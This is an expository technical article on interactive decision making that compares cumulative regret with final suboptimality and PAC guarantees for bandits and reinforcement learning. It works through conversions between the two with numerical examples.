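# Regret and PAC Guarantees in Interactive Decision Making: Cumulative Versus Final Suboptimality

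## What do cumulative regret and final suboptimality measure?

Interactive decision making is the branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms, called learners, that gather their own data by acting. A learner tries something, observes the result, and uses everything it has observed so far to choose what to try next. Examples include adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and reinforcement learning. These problems are difficult in a way that ordinary supervised learning is not, because the learner directly observes only the outcome of the option it picked.

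Cumulative regret adds up the reward a learner loses, round by round, by not playing the best option. Final suboptimality is the shortfall of the decision the learner outputs when the interaction ends. Which measure makes sense depends on whether mistakes made during learning cause harm. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two kinds of trial. In a trial on severely ill patients, everyone who gets the worse treatment is harmed, so cumulative regret is the natural measure. A firm testing skin cream formulas loses almost nothing when a volunteer gets a mediocre one and cares about the formula it eventually sells, so final suboptimality is the natural measure.

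A guarantee on cumulative regret sometimes yields a guarantee on final suboptimality, and vice versa, but the resulting guarantee can be weaker by an amount that depends on the problem. Calculating that amount requires exact definitions of both measures.

### The protocol

*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) uses a protocol that covers almost every case in the literature. The interaction lasts T rounds. In round t, the learner picks a decision πₜ from a set of allowed decisions. The learner then receives a numerical reward, and possibly a further observation, both drawn from a distribution that depends on the decision.

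A model fully describes such an environment by assigning a distribution of rewards and observations to every decision. One true model generates all the data. The learner does not know which model that is, only that it belongs to a set of candidates called the model class. The class encodes prior knowledge, for instance that mean reward changes linearly with the dose of a drug. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true model. It holds automatically when the class contains every conceivable model, but it is restrictive when the class is narrow.

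The simplest instance is the K-armed bandit, where the decisions are K arms, each with an unknown mean reward. The learner observes only the reward of the arm it pulls.

In reinforcement learning, the learner interacts with a Markov decision process, a system that moves among a set of states. At each step the learner sees the current state, takes an action and receives a reward. The system then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the step, the current state and the action. In the episodic version, the process restarts after a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, and each run is called an episode. A policy is a rule that specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state at every step.

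This fits the protocol if each decision is a whole policy and each round is a whole episode. The learner commits to a policy before the episode starts, the reward is the sum of the episode's H rewards, and the observation is the trajectory, meaning the full list of states, actions and rewards. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, a deterministic policy consists of 50 binary choices, so there are 2⁵⁰ such policies, about a million billion. No learner could try each one once, as it would try the arms of a bandit, but the trajectory from one policy also gives information about every other policy that would have taken some of the same actions in the same states.

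Papers scale rewards differently, which can mislead a reader comparing bounds. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) normalise rewards so that the total for an episode lies between 0 and 1. Jamieson's lecture slides, *Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the total run up to H. A loss of 0.1 per episode is a tenth of the maximum total reward under the first convention but may be negligible under the second.

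### The two scores

Write f(π) for the mean reward of decision π under the true model, and π* for the decision with the highest mean. The suboptimality of π is f(π*) − f(π). The learner may randomise, so in round t it draws πₜ from a distribution pₜ that it has chosen on the basis of the earlier rounds. Foster, Golowich and Han define cumulative regret as

Reg(T) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ E[f(π*) − f(πₜ)], with πₜ drawn from pₜ.

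After the last round the learner uses all its data to choose an output decision π̂, again possibly at random, from a distribution p. Final suboptimality is

Risk(T) = E[f(π*) − f(π̂)], with π̂ drawn from p.

Bandit papers call the final suboptimality, Risk(T), simple regret. With mean rewards between 0 and 1, Reg(T) lies between 0 and T while Risk(T) lies between 0 and 1, so Risk(T) should be compared with the average regret per round, Reg(T)/T. Regret is "sublinear" when this average goes to zero as T grows.

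Both formulas use mean rewards, so a lucky or unlucky draw does not affect the score. Some authors compare realised rewards instead, and Foster and Rakhlin note that the two versions of regret agree up to a term of order √T. Both scores also compare the learner with the best decision available. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, warn that if the comparison policy is poor, a learner can have small regret and still be of little use.

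Bubeck and colleagues split an algorithm into an allocation strategy, which chooses the arms to pull, and a recommendation strategy, which outputs an arm at the end. The recommended arm can be one that the learner seldom pulled.

### Three arms and 900 rounds

Suppose a learner has three arms that pay 1 or 0, with mean rewards 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. It pulls each arm 300 times, in rotation, and then outputs the arm with the highest average. Its regret is 300 × 0 + 300 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.2 = 90, an average of 0.1 per round. This average doesn't fall with more rotations because the learner doesn't use the rewards it sees to choose which arm to pull next.

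Its final decision is another matter. A single reward from the first arm has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and one from the second has variance 0.25. The difference between their two averages over 300 pulls is therefore roughly normal, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation √(0.49/300) ≈ 0.040. The second arm comes out ahead only when this difference falls below zero, which lies 2.47 standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 0.0067. For the third arm to beat the first takes a deviation of 5 standard deviations, or about 3 chances in 10 million. So

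Risk(900) ≈ 0.1 × 0.0067 + 0.2 × 0.0000003 ≈ 0.0007.

The learner outputs the best arm more than 99% of the time, and its expected final loss is about 150 times smaller than its average loss per round.

For the same procedure with any rewards between 0 and 1, Bubeck and colleagues prove that the expected final suboptimality is at most the sum, over the inferior arms, of Δ exp(−Δ²⌊T/K⌋), where Δ is the arm's gap to the best arm. Here the bound is 0.005, seven times the estimate from the normal approximation. Doubling the run to 1,800 rounds doubles the regret to 180 and divides this bound by 20.

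Now take a learner that pulls the middle arm 900 times and then outputs it. Its regret is also exactly 90, but its final suboptimality is 0.1. Two learners can thus have the same regret on the same problem while their final suboptimality differs by a factor of 150. The output rule also matters. If the rotating learner had drawn its output at random from the arms it played, which is the standard way to turn a regret bound into a final guarantee, its expected final suboptimality would also have been 0.1.

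### PAC guarantees, budgets and stopping rules

Most results on final decisions take a form known as PAC, for probably approximately correct. A learner is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its output decision is at most ε worse than the best. The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, since the learner does not know which one it faces. The number of rounds or episodes that a learner needs to achieve this is its sample complexity. (Some reinforcement learning papers use "PAC" for a bound on the number of rounds in which the learner is more than ε suboptimal, which is a different guarantee.)

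Requiring the guarantee to hold for every model makes it harder to meet. On the three arms above, 900 evenly split rounds meet the condition for ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.01, because the chance of outputting a wrong arm is 0.0067. If the second mean is 0.55 instead of 0.5, the same procedure outputs the wrong arm about 11 percent of the time, at a loss of 0.05. By the same normal approximation, a (0.04, 0.01)-PAC guarantee over all three-armed bandits of this type needs around 6,200 evenly split rounds, which allows for both other arms having means 0.04 below the best. In general, an even split needs a number of rounds proportional to K/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so halving ε quadruples the number of rounds.

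Such an experiment can have either a fixed budget or a fixed confidence level. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both settings for the task of finding the single best arm, which is the case ε = 0. Under a fixed budget, the learner must answer after B pulls and is scored by the probability that its answer is wrong. Under fixed confidence, the learner is given δ and pulls arms until its own stopping rule is met, at a random time τ. The probability that it stops with a wrong answer must not exceed δ. Sample complexity is then a number of pulls that τ exceeds with probability at most δ. To compare the two settings, the paper converts a fixed-budget error bound of the form F exp(−B/H) into a number of pulls by solving for the B that brings the error down to δ, which gives H ln(F/δ).

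The settings differ because a fixed-confidence learner must certify its answer. In the three-arm example, an outside observer who knows the means can calculate that 300 pulls of each arm give the right answer 99.3 percent of the time. The learner cannot do this calculation because it does not know the means. Suppose it stops only when the confidence intervals around the arms' averages no longer overlap. With the simple intervals in Jamieson's slides, a δ of 0.01 and a cap of 10,000 rounds, separating 0.6 from 0.5 takes about 3,100 pulls of each arm, about ten times as many. Much of the excess arises because the intervals are wider than necessary. Better stopping rules need fewer pulls, but certification usually still requires some extra ones.

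Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the fixed-budget setting is never much harder than the fixed-confidence one. They turn any fixed-confidence algorithm whose sample complexity is A ln(1/δ) into a fixed-budget one that needs A ln(A/δ) · ln ln(1/δ) pulls, and A need not be known in advance. The construction divides the budget into equal stages. In the first stage it runs the algorithm with an extremely small δ and cuts it off if it has not stopped by the end of the stage. It then increases δ and tries again, and it outputs the first arm that any stage returns. An early answer therefore has a very small error probability. Carpentier and Locatelli found bandits in 2016 on which every fixed-budget learner needs an extra logarithmic factor, so the logarithmic loss is not always an artefact of the proof.

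Papers also differ in how they handle randomness. The E in the formulas for Reg(T) and Risk(T) averages only over the learner's own randomisation in choosing a decision, so both quantities still vary from run to run with the data. Foster, Golowich and Han bound the expected values of both over all runs, while Foster and Rakhlin state their bandit bounds with probability at least 1 − δ, as in the PAC definition. Converting one form to the other is easy but sometimes gives a loose bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an (ε, δ)-PAC learner has expected final suboptimality of at most ε + δ. Conversely, by Markov's inequality, a learner is (ε, δ)-PAC once its expected final suboptimality is below εδ. If that expectation shrinks like 1/√T, tightening δ from 0.1 to 0.001 this way takes 10,000 times as many rounds, whereas with a direct argument the number of rounds usually grows only in proportion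 to log(1/δ).

### Worst cases, particular cases and optimism

A minimax bound concerns the hardest model in the class. Foster and Rakhlin define the minimax value as the best performance that any algorithm can guarantee against the worst model for that algorithm. One good algorithm is enough to prove an upper bound on this value, but a lower bound must hold for every algorithm. For regret in a K-armed bandit, the minimax value is of order √(KT), and the hard cases have gaps of about √(K/T), which is 0.058 for three arms and 900 rounds. A much larger gap is quick to detect, and a much smaller one adds little regret per round. An instance-dependent bound instead varies with the gaps of the particular bandit. The standard one for regret sums log(KT/δ)/Δ over the inferior arms, so it grows only logarithmically with T on any fixed bandit but becomes uselessly large as a gap approaches zero. Final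 suboptimality also has both kinds of bound. Bubeck and colleagues prove that for every learner there is some K-armed bandit on which the expected final suboptimality is at least √(K/T)/20, or 0.003 with three arms and 900 rounds. The even split achieves a lower value, 0.0007, on the arms 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 because those arms are not the worst case.

Optimism is the most common way to achieve low regret. An optimistic learner computes an upper limit for each arm's plausible mean and pulls the arm with the highest limit. A greedy learner, which always pulls the arm with the best average so far, can fail badly. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of one arm that always gives a reward of 1/2 and another that gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. If the better arm gives 0 on its first pull, which happens a quarter of the time, the greedy learner never goes back to it. In the upper-confidence-bound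 (UCB) algorithm, the limit is the arm's average plus a margin such as √(2 ln t / n), where n counts the pulls of that arm so far. Suppose that every true mean lies within its margin of the arm's average. Then the chosen arm's limit is at least as high as the best arm's limit, which is at least as high as the best mean. The chosen arm's own mean is at most two margins below its limit, so the loss in that round is at most two margins. Each pull shrinks the chosen arm's margin, so large losses can't recur often. Summing over all rounds gives regret of order √(KT log T).

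We can roughly estimate how this learner would do on the three arms by treating each average as equal to the true mean. UCB keeps the arms' upper limits nearly level, and setting them equal after 900 rounds gives about 579 pulls of the best arm, 212 of the middle one and 109 of the worst. The regret is then about 43, less than half that of the even split. Jamieson's version of the proved bound, with δ = 0.05, is 500, even though a learner that pulled the worst arm every time would lose only 180. Bounds like this show how regret grows with K and T, but they predict regret poorly at short horizons.

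If the optimistic learner outputs the arm with the best average, the same normal approximation gives a chance of a mistake near 0.006, about the same as for the even split. This estimate is cruder than the earlier one because the number of pulls now depends on the rewards. Still, it agrees with simulations by Bubeck and colleagues with 20 arms, where UCB sampling had lower final suboptimality than the even split at moderate horizons because it spent few pulls on clearly bad arms.

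The order reverses in long runs. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the even split has the lower final suboptimality once T is large enough, and how large T must be depends on the gaps. After 9,000 rounds, the level-limits calculation gives a regret of about 140 for UCB and 900 for the even split, but UCB has pulled the middle arm only about 830 times, compared with 3,000 for the even split. UCB's pulls of an inferior arm grow with the logarithm of T, while the even split's grow in proportion to T, so UCB gathers the evidence that separates the two best arms much more slowly.

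## When does a low-regret learner yield a good final decision?

The UCB learner in the last example lost about 43 over 900 rounds, or 0.048 per round, so a decision drawn uniformly at random from those rounds loses 0.048 in expectation. The same averaging turns any bound on cumulative regret into a bound on expected final suboptimality, whatever algorithm the learner uses. High confidence in the output requires extra rounds, and the argument can fail when the learner cannot start over.

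### Averaging over the rounds played

Let a learner play decisions π₁ to π_T. After the last round, draw a number U uniformly from 1 to T, independently of everything that happened in the run, and output π̂ = π_U. Each round has probability 1/T of supplying the output, so the expected loss over this draw is

(1/T) Σₜ [f(π*) − f(πₜ)].

The sum is the cumulative regret of the run. Averaging over all runs gives the identity behind every regret-to-PAC conversion:

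E[Risk(T)] = E[Reg(T)] / T.

If a learner's expected regret over T rounds is at most √(CT), where C measures the difficulty of the problem, then its expected final suboptimality is at most √(C/T). This bound falls to ε once T reaches C/ε². For a K-armed bandit, C is about K, up to logarithmic factors. If C = 10 and ε = 0.1, then 1,000 rounds are enough.

When regret grows faster, a learner needs more rounds to reach the same accuracy. With regret of order T^(4/5), average regret is of order T^(−1/5), so halving ε takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times as many when regret is of order √T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the identity gives no useful guarantee, however good the learner's data. The even split over three arms in the previous section is an example.

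For the K-armed bandit, Jamieson points out that running UCB and then choosing at random from the arms it played needs about K/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, the same as splitting the rounds evenly among the arms. This conversion also gives the best possible worst-case dependence on ε for reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, but it can be far from optimal on particular problems.

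### From online prediction to reinforcement learning

The idea comes from supervised learning, where it is called online-to-batch conversion. An online algorithm receives examples one at a time. For each one, it predicts the label with its current hypothesis, sees the true label, suffers a loss and updates the hypothesis. A batch learner instead takes a whole sample and outputs one hypothesis, which is judged by its risk, the expected loss on a fresh example.

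Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile's *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms* relates the observed loss of any online algorithm to the true risk of its hypotheses, provided that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the loss is bounded. Because the algorithm fixes each hypothesis before the next example arrives, the difference between the hypothesis's loss on that example and its true risk has mean zero given the past. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality then bounds the sum of these differences. With n examples and losses between 0 and 1, the average risk of the hypotheses is at most their average observed loss plus √((2/n) ln(1/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

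Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues credit Littlestone with proposing in 1989 to test every hypothesis from the run on a separate validation set, and Helmbold and Warmuth with bounding the expected risk of a hypothesis drawn at random. Their own method picks one good hypothesis without a validation set. It scores each hypothesis on the examples that arrived after the algorithm produced it, adds a penalty that is larger when few such examples remain, and keeps the hypothesis with the lowest total.

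That selection step needs no extra data because one labelled example gives the loss of every hypothesis. A bandit learner observes only the reward of the arm it pulled, so it needs additional rounds to check each candidate. This is the main reason high confidence requires more samples in interactive problems.

Even in supervised learning, converting a regret bound into an excess risk bound can give a slightly weaker guarantee than necessary. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) notes that converting its own online guarantee leaves a provably unnecessary factor of log n in the excess risk.

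*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) applies the argument to episodic reinforcement learning. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each state and action, and the paper's version adds an optimistic bonus to entries it has rarely tried. The paper proves a regret bound for this algorithm, then picks one of the K policies from the run at random. With probability at least 2/3, that policy's suboptimality is at most three times the average regret per episode.

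Here T counts individual steps, so T = KH for K episodes of H steps each. The simpler variant of the algorithm has regret of order √(H⁴SAT) with S states and A actions. Dividing by K gives an average loss per episode of order √(H⁵SA/K), so reaching an average loss of ε takes about H⁵SA/ε² episodes. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) uses the same calculation for a variant that rarely changes its policy.

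### Which decision to hand over

A random draw is the only output rule for which the identity holds without further assumptions, but other rules often do better. On the three arms, after 900 rounds of UCB, a random draw gives a loss of 0.048, while choosing the arm with the best average gives the wrong arm less than 1 percent of the time.

If a learner in a K-armed bandit outputs the arm it pulled most, that arm's gap is at most K · Reg(T)/T. The arm has at least T/K pulls, and its gap times T/K is at most the total regret. The gap can be nearly K times the average regret. Suppose nine of ten arms are equally good and the tenth is 0.1 worse. If a learner pulls the tenth arm 109 times in 1,000 rounds and each of the others 99 times, its average regret is about 0.011, but its most-played arm has a gap of 0.1.

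The bound for outputting the most-played arm is much better if the learner plays one arm in more than half of the rounds, since that arm's loss is then at most twice the average regret. UCB pulls the best of the three arms about 579 times in 900, so this rule would usually output the best arm. In reinforcement learning the rule is often useless, because a learner with 2⁵⁰ policies to choose from may never play the same one twice.

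**The average decision.** Some decisions, such as a dose or a budget split across channels, are numbers or vectors that can be averaged. If the mean reward f is concave, meaning that it lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points, the reward of the average decision is at least the average reward of the decisions played. The average decision therefore falls short of the best reward by at most Reg(T)/T in every run, without a random draw. Any regret bound that holds with probability 1 − δ gives a bound on this shortfall with the same probability. For convex losses in supervised learning, the survey *Online Learning* (2018) bounds the expected loss of the average predictor by the average observed loss plus √((2/T) ln(1/δ)).

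When the reward function is not concave, averaging a low-regret learner's decisions can produce a bad final decision. If a low dose and a high dose of some drug both work but a medium dose does not, a learner that alternates between the two good doses has no regret, but its average dose is a medium one, which does not work.

Averaging policies requires the same care. Suppose two policies for a two-step problem are both worth 1. Policy A goes left and acts correctly there, but would act wrongly in the right-hand state. Policy B goes right and acts correctly there, but would act wrongly in the left-hand state. Averaging their action probabilities state by state gives a policy that acts wrongly half the time in either state, so it is worth only 1/2. Drawing A or B at random before the episode and following it to the end is worth 1. In reinforcement learning papers, an average of policies means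 this kind of draw.

Low regret guarantees nothing about the last decision. Any learner with regret of order √T can be changed to play the worst decision in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. This affects at most √T rounds, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the regret grows by at most √T and keeps the same order. But a run of 900 rounds now ends on the worst decision, because 900 is a square. UCB behaves a little like this even without the change, since it never entirely stops returning to inferior arms. A guarantee on the last decision requires a modified algorithm. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes one modification, due to Cutkosky, that works for almost any online algorithm when the losses are convex.

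### The price of confidence

The identity bounds only an expected loss. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, which is why an (ε, δ)-PAC guarantee follows once the expected loss is down to εδ. With regret √(CT), this takes

T = C/(ε²δ²)

rounds. For C = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expected loss has to be 0.005, and T = 10/0.005² = 400,000.

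Suppose that over 400,000 rounds a learner plays the best decision 95 percent of the time and otherwise plays one that is just over 0.1 worse. Its regret is about 20,000 × 0.1 = 2,000, which matches the bound √(10 × 400,000), and a decision drawn at random from its rounds is the bad one 5 percent of the time. The regret bound alone permits this learner, so no sharper inequality can guarantee that a random draw picks the bad decision less often.

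Papers often absorb the conversion's factor of 1/δ into their logarithmic factors. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove the conversion with this factor and then set δ = 1/log(SAH). The factor is then only logarithmic, and the success probability tends to 1 as the problem grows. But in a small problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, δ is 1/ln(100), which allows a failure probability of about 0.22.

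#### Handing over the whole mixture

Another approach is to keep all T decisions and draw one at random each time someone needs to act. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2022) describe this in a footnote to *Beyond No Regret*. Many algorithms have regret of order √(T log(1/δ)) with probability 1 − δ, so after about log(1/δ)/ε² rounds, ignoring the factor for problem size, the mean loss over these draws is at most ε with probability 1 − δ.

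The guarantee covers only the mean loss. Suppose that 90 percent of the mixture is optimal and 10 percent loses the whole reward of 1, so the mean loss is 0.1. A website that draws a new decision for each visitor loses 0.1 per visitor on average. A hospital that draws once and adopts the result as its protocol has a 10 percent chance of losing the whole reward on every patient. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that the variance stays large and that the usual PAC definition requires a single policy, so they state the conversion with a 1/δ² dependence.

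#### Running several copies and testing the results

The factor 1/δ² comes from requiring a single draw to fail with probability at most δ. Several independent draws can reach the same failure probability with fewer samples. The method in Jamieson's slides is to run about log₂(1/δ) independent trials and return the policy that does best empirically.

Suppose we run m independent copies of the learner for C/(ε/4)² = 16C/ε² rounds each and draw one decision from each copy. Each draw has an expected loss of at most ε/4, so by Markov's inequality its loss exceeds ε/2 with probability at most 1/2. All m draws have loss above ε/2 with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ.

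The learner then plays each of the m candidates n times and outputs the one with the highest average reward. If every average is within ε/4 of its true mean, the output is at most ε/2 worse than the best candidate. It is therefore at most ε worse than the best decision, provided the best candidate is within ε/2 of that decision. For rewards between 0 and 1, by Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, the probability that some average is off by more than ε/4 is at most 2m exp(−nε²/8).

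With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, each copy runs for 16,000 rounds. Six copies take 96,000 rounds and all fail with probability at most 1/64 = 0.016. Testing each candidate 5,000 times takes another 30,000 rounds and fails with probability at most 12 exp(−6.25) = 0.023. The total is 126,000 rounds with a failure probability below 0.04, against 400,000 rounds for a single draw. (Five copies with slightly longer tests would also do, for about 106,000.)

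| δ | One draw, by Markov | Copies | Test rounds per candidate | Total with testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25,000 | 3 | 3,600 | 58,800 |
| 0.05 | 400,000 | 6 | 5,000 | 126,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000,000 | 11 | 8,600 | 270,600 |

The single draw needs fewer samples than testing several copies at δ = 0.2, but too many to be practical at δ = 0.001. Both the number of copies and the length of each test grow with log(1/δ), so the total number of test samples grows with log(1/δ)². *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the same dependence for an improved conversion by Kaufmann and colleagues.

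If the regret bound holds with high probability, the experimenter can run the learner once instead of running several copies. Suppose regret stays below √(10T) in at least 99 percent of runs. In those runs, the average loss over 16,000 rounds is at most 0.025, and six decisions drawn from a single run can serve as the six candidates. The total drops to 46,000 rounds, and the three failure probabilities add up to 0.049. The saving in rounds is smaller than it looks because the constant C in a high-probability bound usually contains a log(1/δ) of its own.

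Testing is necessary either way. A policy that the learner played once has only one noisy reward, and the highest of six such rewards could be due to luck, so it would not show that the policy behind it is good.

### What the conversion assumes

**The environment stays fixed.** The identity assumes the same f in every round and at the final decision. Suppose arm A gives reward 1 and arm B gives 0 for the first half of a run, and then the two swap. Either arm alone earns T/2 over the run. A learner that switches with the arms earns T, so its regret against the best single arm is −T/2. But a random draw from its past choices is arm A half the time, and arm A now gives no reward.

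Some regret bounds hold even when parts of the environment change, but such a bound does not always guarantee a good final policy. Jin and colleagues let an adversary choose the starting state of every episode when they bound regret, but they assume a fixed distribution over starting states when they convert regret into a guarantee on the final policy. Without that assumption, the starting state could alternate between x and y, and a learner that had learned the pattern could alternate between a policy that is optimal only from x and one that is optimal only from y. The learner would have no regret, but each of its policies would fail from the other state.

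Chen and colleagues handle random starting states by adding a step at the beginning of each episode. This step has one state, one action and no reward, and it leads to the real starting state at random. Every episode then begins in the same state, and the horizon grows only from H to H + 1. The learner must still commit to its policy before it sees the real starting state. Otherwise, it could again play policies that are good only for that state.

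**The experimenter can play a past decision again.** This requires storing the decision in a reusable form. If the learner sees information about each customer before acting, the experimenter needs to store the rule that mapped customers to actions in that round, because the action chosen for one customer may not suit another. Storing thousands of rules or policies may take a lot of memory, but an experimenter who needs only a single draw can pick the round U before the run starts and save only the decision played in that round.

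The decision must also keep its mean reward when it is repeated. A surprise discount, for example, may bring in customers once and then teach them to wait for the next one. The learner can still offer the discount, but its mean reward is now lower, which is another way for the environment to change.

**The regret bound is known in advance.** The experimenter needs C to choose T. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* describes conversion as using the low-regret learner to gather data, with a stopping rule that ignores the data and ends the run after a preset number of episodes. If the bound is 10 times too large, the preset T is 100 times too large. Bounds this loose are common. On the three arms, Jamieson's bound was 500, while the estimated regret was 43.

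Without a valid regret bound, the conversion gives no guarantee for any T. The learner may be doing very well, but the identity alone is not enough to tell.

An optimistic learner already computes upper limits on what each policy could earn, and it can compute lower limits from the same data. *From regret to PAC RL* (Kaufmann, 2025) presents a version that stops when the upper limit on the best possible value is within ε of the lower limit, so the stopping time depends on the data. It then outputs the policy with the highest lower limit. The number of episodes grows with log(1/δ) rather than 1/δ², which matches the known lower bound in its dependence on δ. However, the stopping rule needs the algorithm's internal limits, whereas conversion treats the algorithm as a black box.

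### One unbroken run

Episodic problems restart after every H steps, but many real systems, such as a data centre's cooling system or a warehouse, continue from their current state without ever restarting.

Two criteria are common for such problems. Under average reward, a policy's value is its long-run reward per step if followed forever. Under discounted reward, its value from a given state is the total future reward, with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ for some γ below 1. Both values describe what happens if the learner sticks with the policy, but a learner that keeps improving does not stick with any policy for long.

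The conversion can fail badly here. In an example with two states, x and y, moving to the other state earns 1 and staying earns 0, so the best policy always moves. A learner starts in x. It uses the policy "move in x, stay in y" on odd steps and "stay in x, move in y" on even steps, so it moves on every step, collects 1 each time and has no regret. But either policy, followed on its own, moves at most once and then stays put forever, earning nothing more. A policy drawn at random from those the learner used therefore has a long-run average reward of 0.

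This cannot happen in the episodic setting, because the learner commits to a policy for the whole episode and regret measures how far that policy's full value falls below the optimal value.

Without restarts, the learner also cannot run the independent copies, since the second would begin wherever the first stopped. In some systems, it can enter a state from which it can never get back to where it was, whereas an episodic learner that does so loses only one episode. For this reason, work on average reward often assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other.

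Kaufmann's slides show how much less is known here. With a simulator that can produce a sample from any state and action on request, an existing algorithm has the best possible dependence on ε, but it requires the span of the optimal bias as an input. The span is the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make under the best policy. No fixed number of samples is enough to estimate it in every problem. In one of Kaufmann's three-state examples, with a transition probability set to 0.01, the span is 1/2 if a certain mean reward is slightly below 1/2 and about 50 if that reward is slightly above 1/2.

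The diameter D is easier to estimate. It is the expected number of steps the fastest route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. Estimating it first gives a method that needs about SAD/ε² samples from the simulator when ε is small. In a single run without a simulator, the corresponding algorithm needs about SAD²/ε² samples, and as of June 2025 Kaufmann knew of no algorithm with the best possible worst-case rate.

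The discounted case has the same difficulty, although *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the optimistic Q-learning of Jin and colleagues to it. Discounting is much easier to handle if the experimenter can reset the environment. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after the first 690 steps add up to less than 0.1. Cutting the run into 690-step episodes therefore changes each policy's value by less than 0.1, and the episodic conversion applies.

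### Learning from pairwise preferences

Sometimes people can't put a number on a reward but can say which of two results they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, a person often sees two answers and picks the one they prefer.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) study a learner that plays two policies in each round and sees a preference between them. Their dueling regret is the average suboptimality of the two policies, summed over rounds. Both policies have to be good, since a person using a deployed product has to look at both answers.

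The averaging identity also holds for dueling regret. A policy drawn uniformly at random from all 2T policies has expected suboptimality equal to the expected dueling regret divided by T. Drawing from only the first policy of each pair at most doubles this value, because the second policies can't have negative suboptimality.

Kausik and colleagues state a stronger bound, but their proof establishes it only for the mean loss of the mixture. They claim that if dueling regret is at most R with probability 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ, a randomly drawn policy loses at most R/T plus a term of order √(log(1/δ)/T). The proof replaces the drawn policy's value with its average over the draw, and the bound can fail for a single draw. For example, a learner that plays two policies each 0.1 below the best in a tenth of its rounds, and the best policy in the rest, has an average regret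 of 0.01. A policy drawn from its record still loses 0.1 with probability 0.1, however long the run. Finding a single good policy with high confidence still requires either the 1/δ² factor or a round of testing.

They also show that an ordinary low-regret learner can have dueling regret that grows in proportion to T if it treats each pair of policies as a single decision and the preference for the first policy as its reward. This learner maximises the difference in value between the two policies, so it learns to play the best policy in the first position and the worst in the second. Its final decision can still be excellent if it is drawn only from the first position, because, by the same proof, the total loss of the first policies grows more slowly than T.

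Testing candidates is also harder with preferences. Suppose that policy A always produces a result worth 0.4, while policy B produces a result worth 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise. B has the higher mean, 0.45. But if people always prefer the better result, A wins 55 percent of the comparisons, so a test that keeps the winner will choose A. This problem doesn't arise if the probability of preferring a result rises linearly with the difference in reward, because the average preference then depends only on the difference between the two means.

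## Does a PAC guarantee imply low regret, and can one guarantee give both?

A learner with regret √(CT) yields a decision that is within ε of the best, on average, after C/ε² rounds. Conversely, a method that finds an ε-optimal decision in C/ε² rounds gives a regret bound that grows like T^(2/3), and a PAC guarantee at one value of ε does not imply a better one. A guarantee that holds for every ε at once does give √T regret.

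### Explore, then commit

The simplest way to turn a PAC method into a regret bound is called explore-then-commit. The learner spends C/ε² rounds finding an ε-optimal decision and plays that decision in every remaining round. With rewards between 0 and 1, an exploration round loses at most 1 and a later round loses at most ε, so

Reg(T) ≤ C/ε² + εT.

A smaller ε lengthens the exploration but lowers the loss in every later round. The sum is smallest at ε = (2C/T)^(1/3), where it is about 1.9 · C^(1/3) T^(2/3).

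With C = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the ε that minimizes total regret is 0.027. Exploration then takes about 13,600 rounds and the remaining rounds lose up to 27,100, for a total regret of about 41,000. A learner with regret √(CT) loses about 3,200. The first total is 6 times the second at 10,000 rounds, 13 times at a million and 28 times at 100 million.

These figures assume that the exploration succeeds. With probability δ, the learner may commit to a bad decision and lose up to 1 in every later round, which can add as much as δT to the expected regret. If the learner knows T, it can set δ = 1/T to keep this term at most 1. This increases C, usually by a factor of log T.

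### Dropping bad decisions along the way

Explore-then-commit may waste rounds by playing a bad decision until exploration ends, long after there is enough data to rule it out. A bandit learner can avoid this by working in phases with ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

In each phase, the learner pulls every surviving arm about 1/ε² times, up to a logarithmic factor, so that each average is within ε of the true mean. It then drops every arm whose average is more than 2ε below the highest one. The best arm survives because errors of at most ε in two averages cannot put it more than 2ε behind. Any other survivor has a gap of at most 4ε, because its average is at most 2ε below the best arm's and each of the two averages is off by at most ε.

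Every round of the next phase therefore loses at most 4ε. That phase has up to four times as many rounds, but the limit on the loss per round is half as large, so the bound on total loss at most doubles from one phase to the next. The loss in round t is at most a constant times √(K/t), up to logarithmic factors. The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T, so the regret is at most of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

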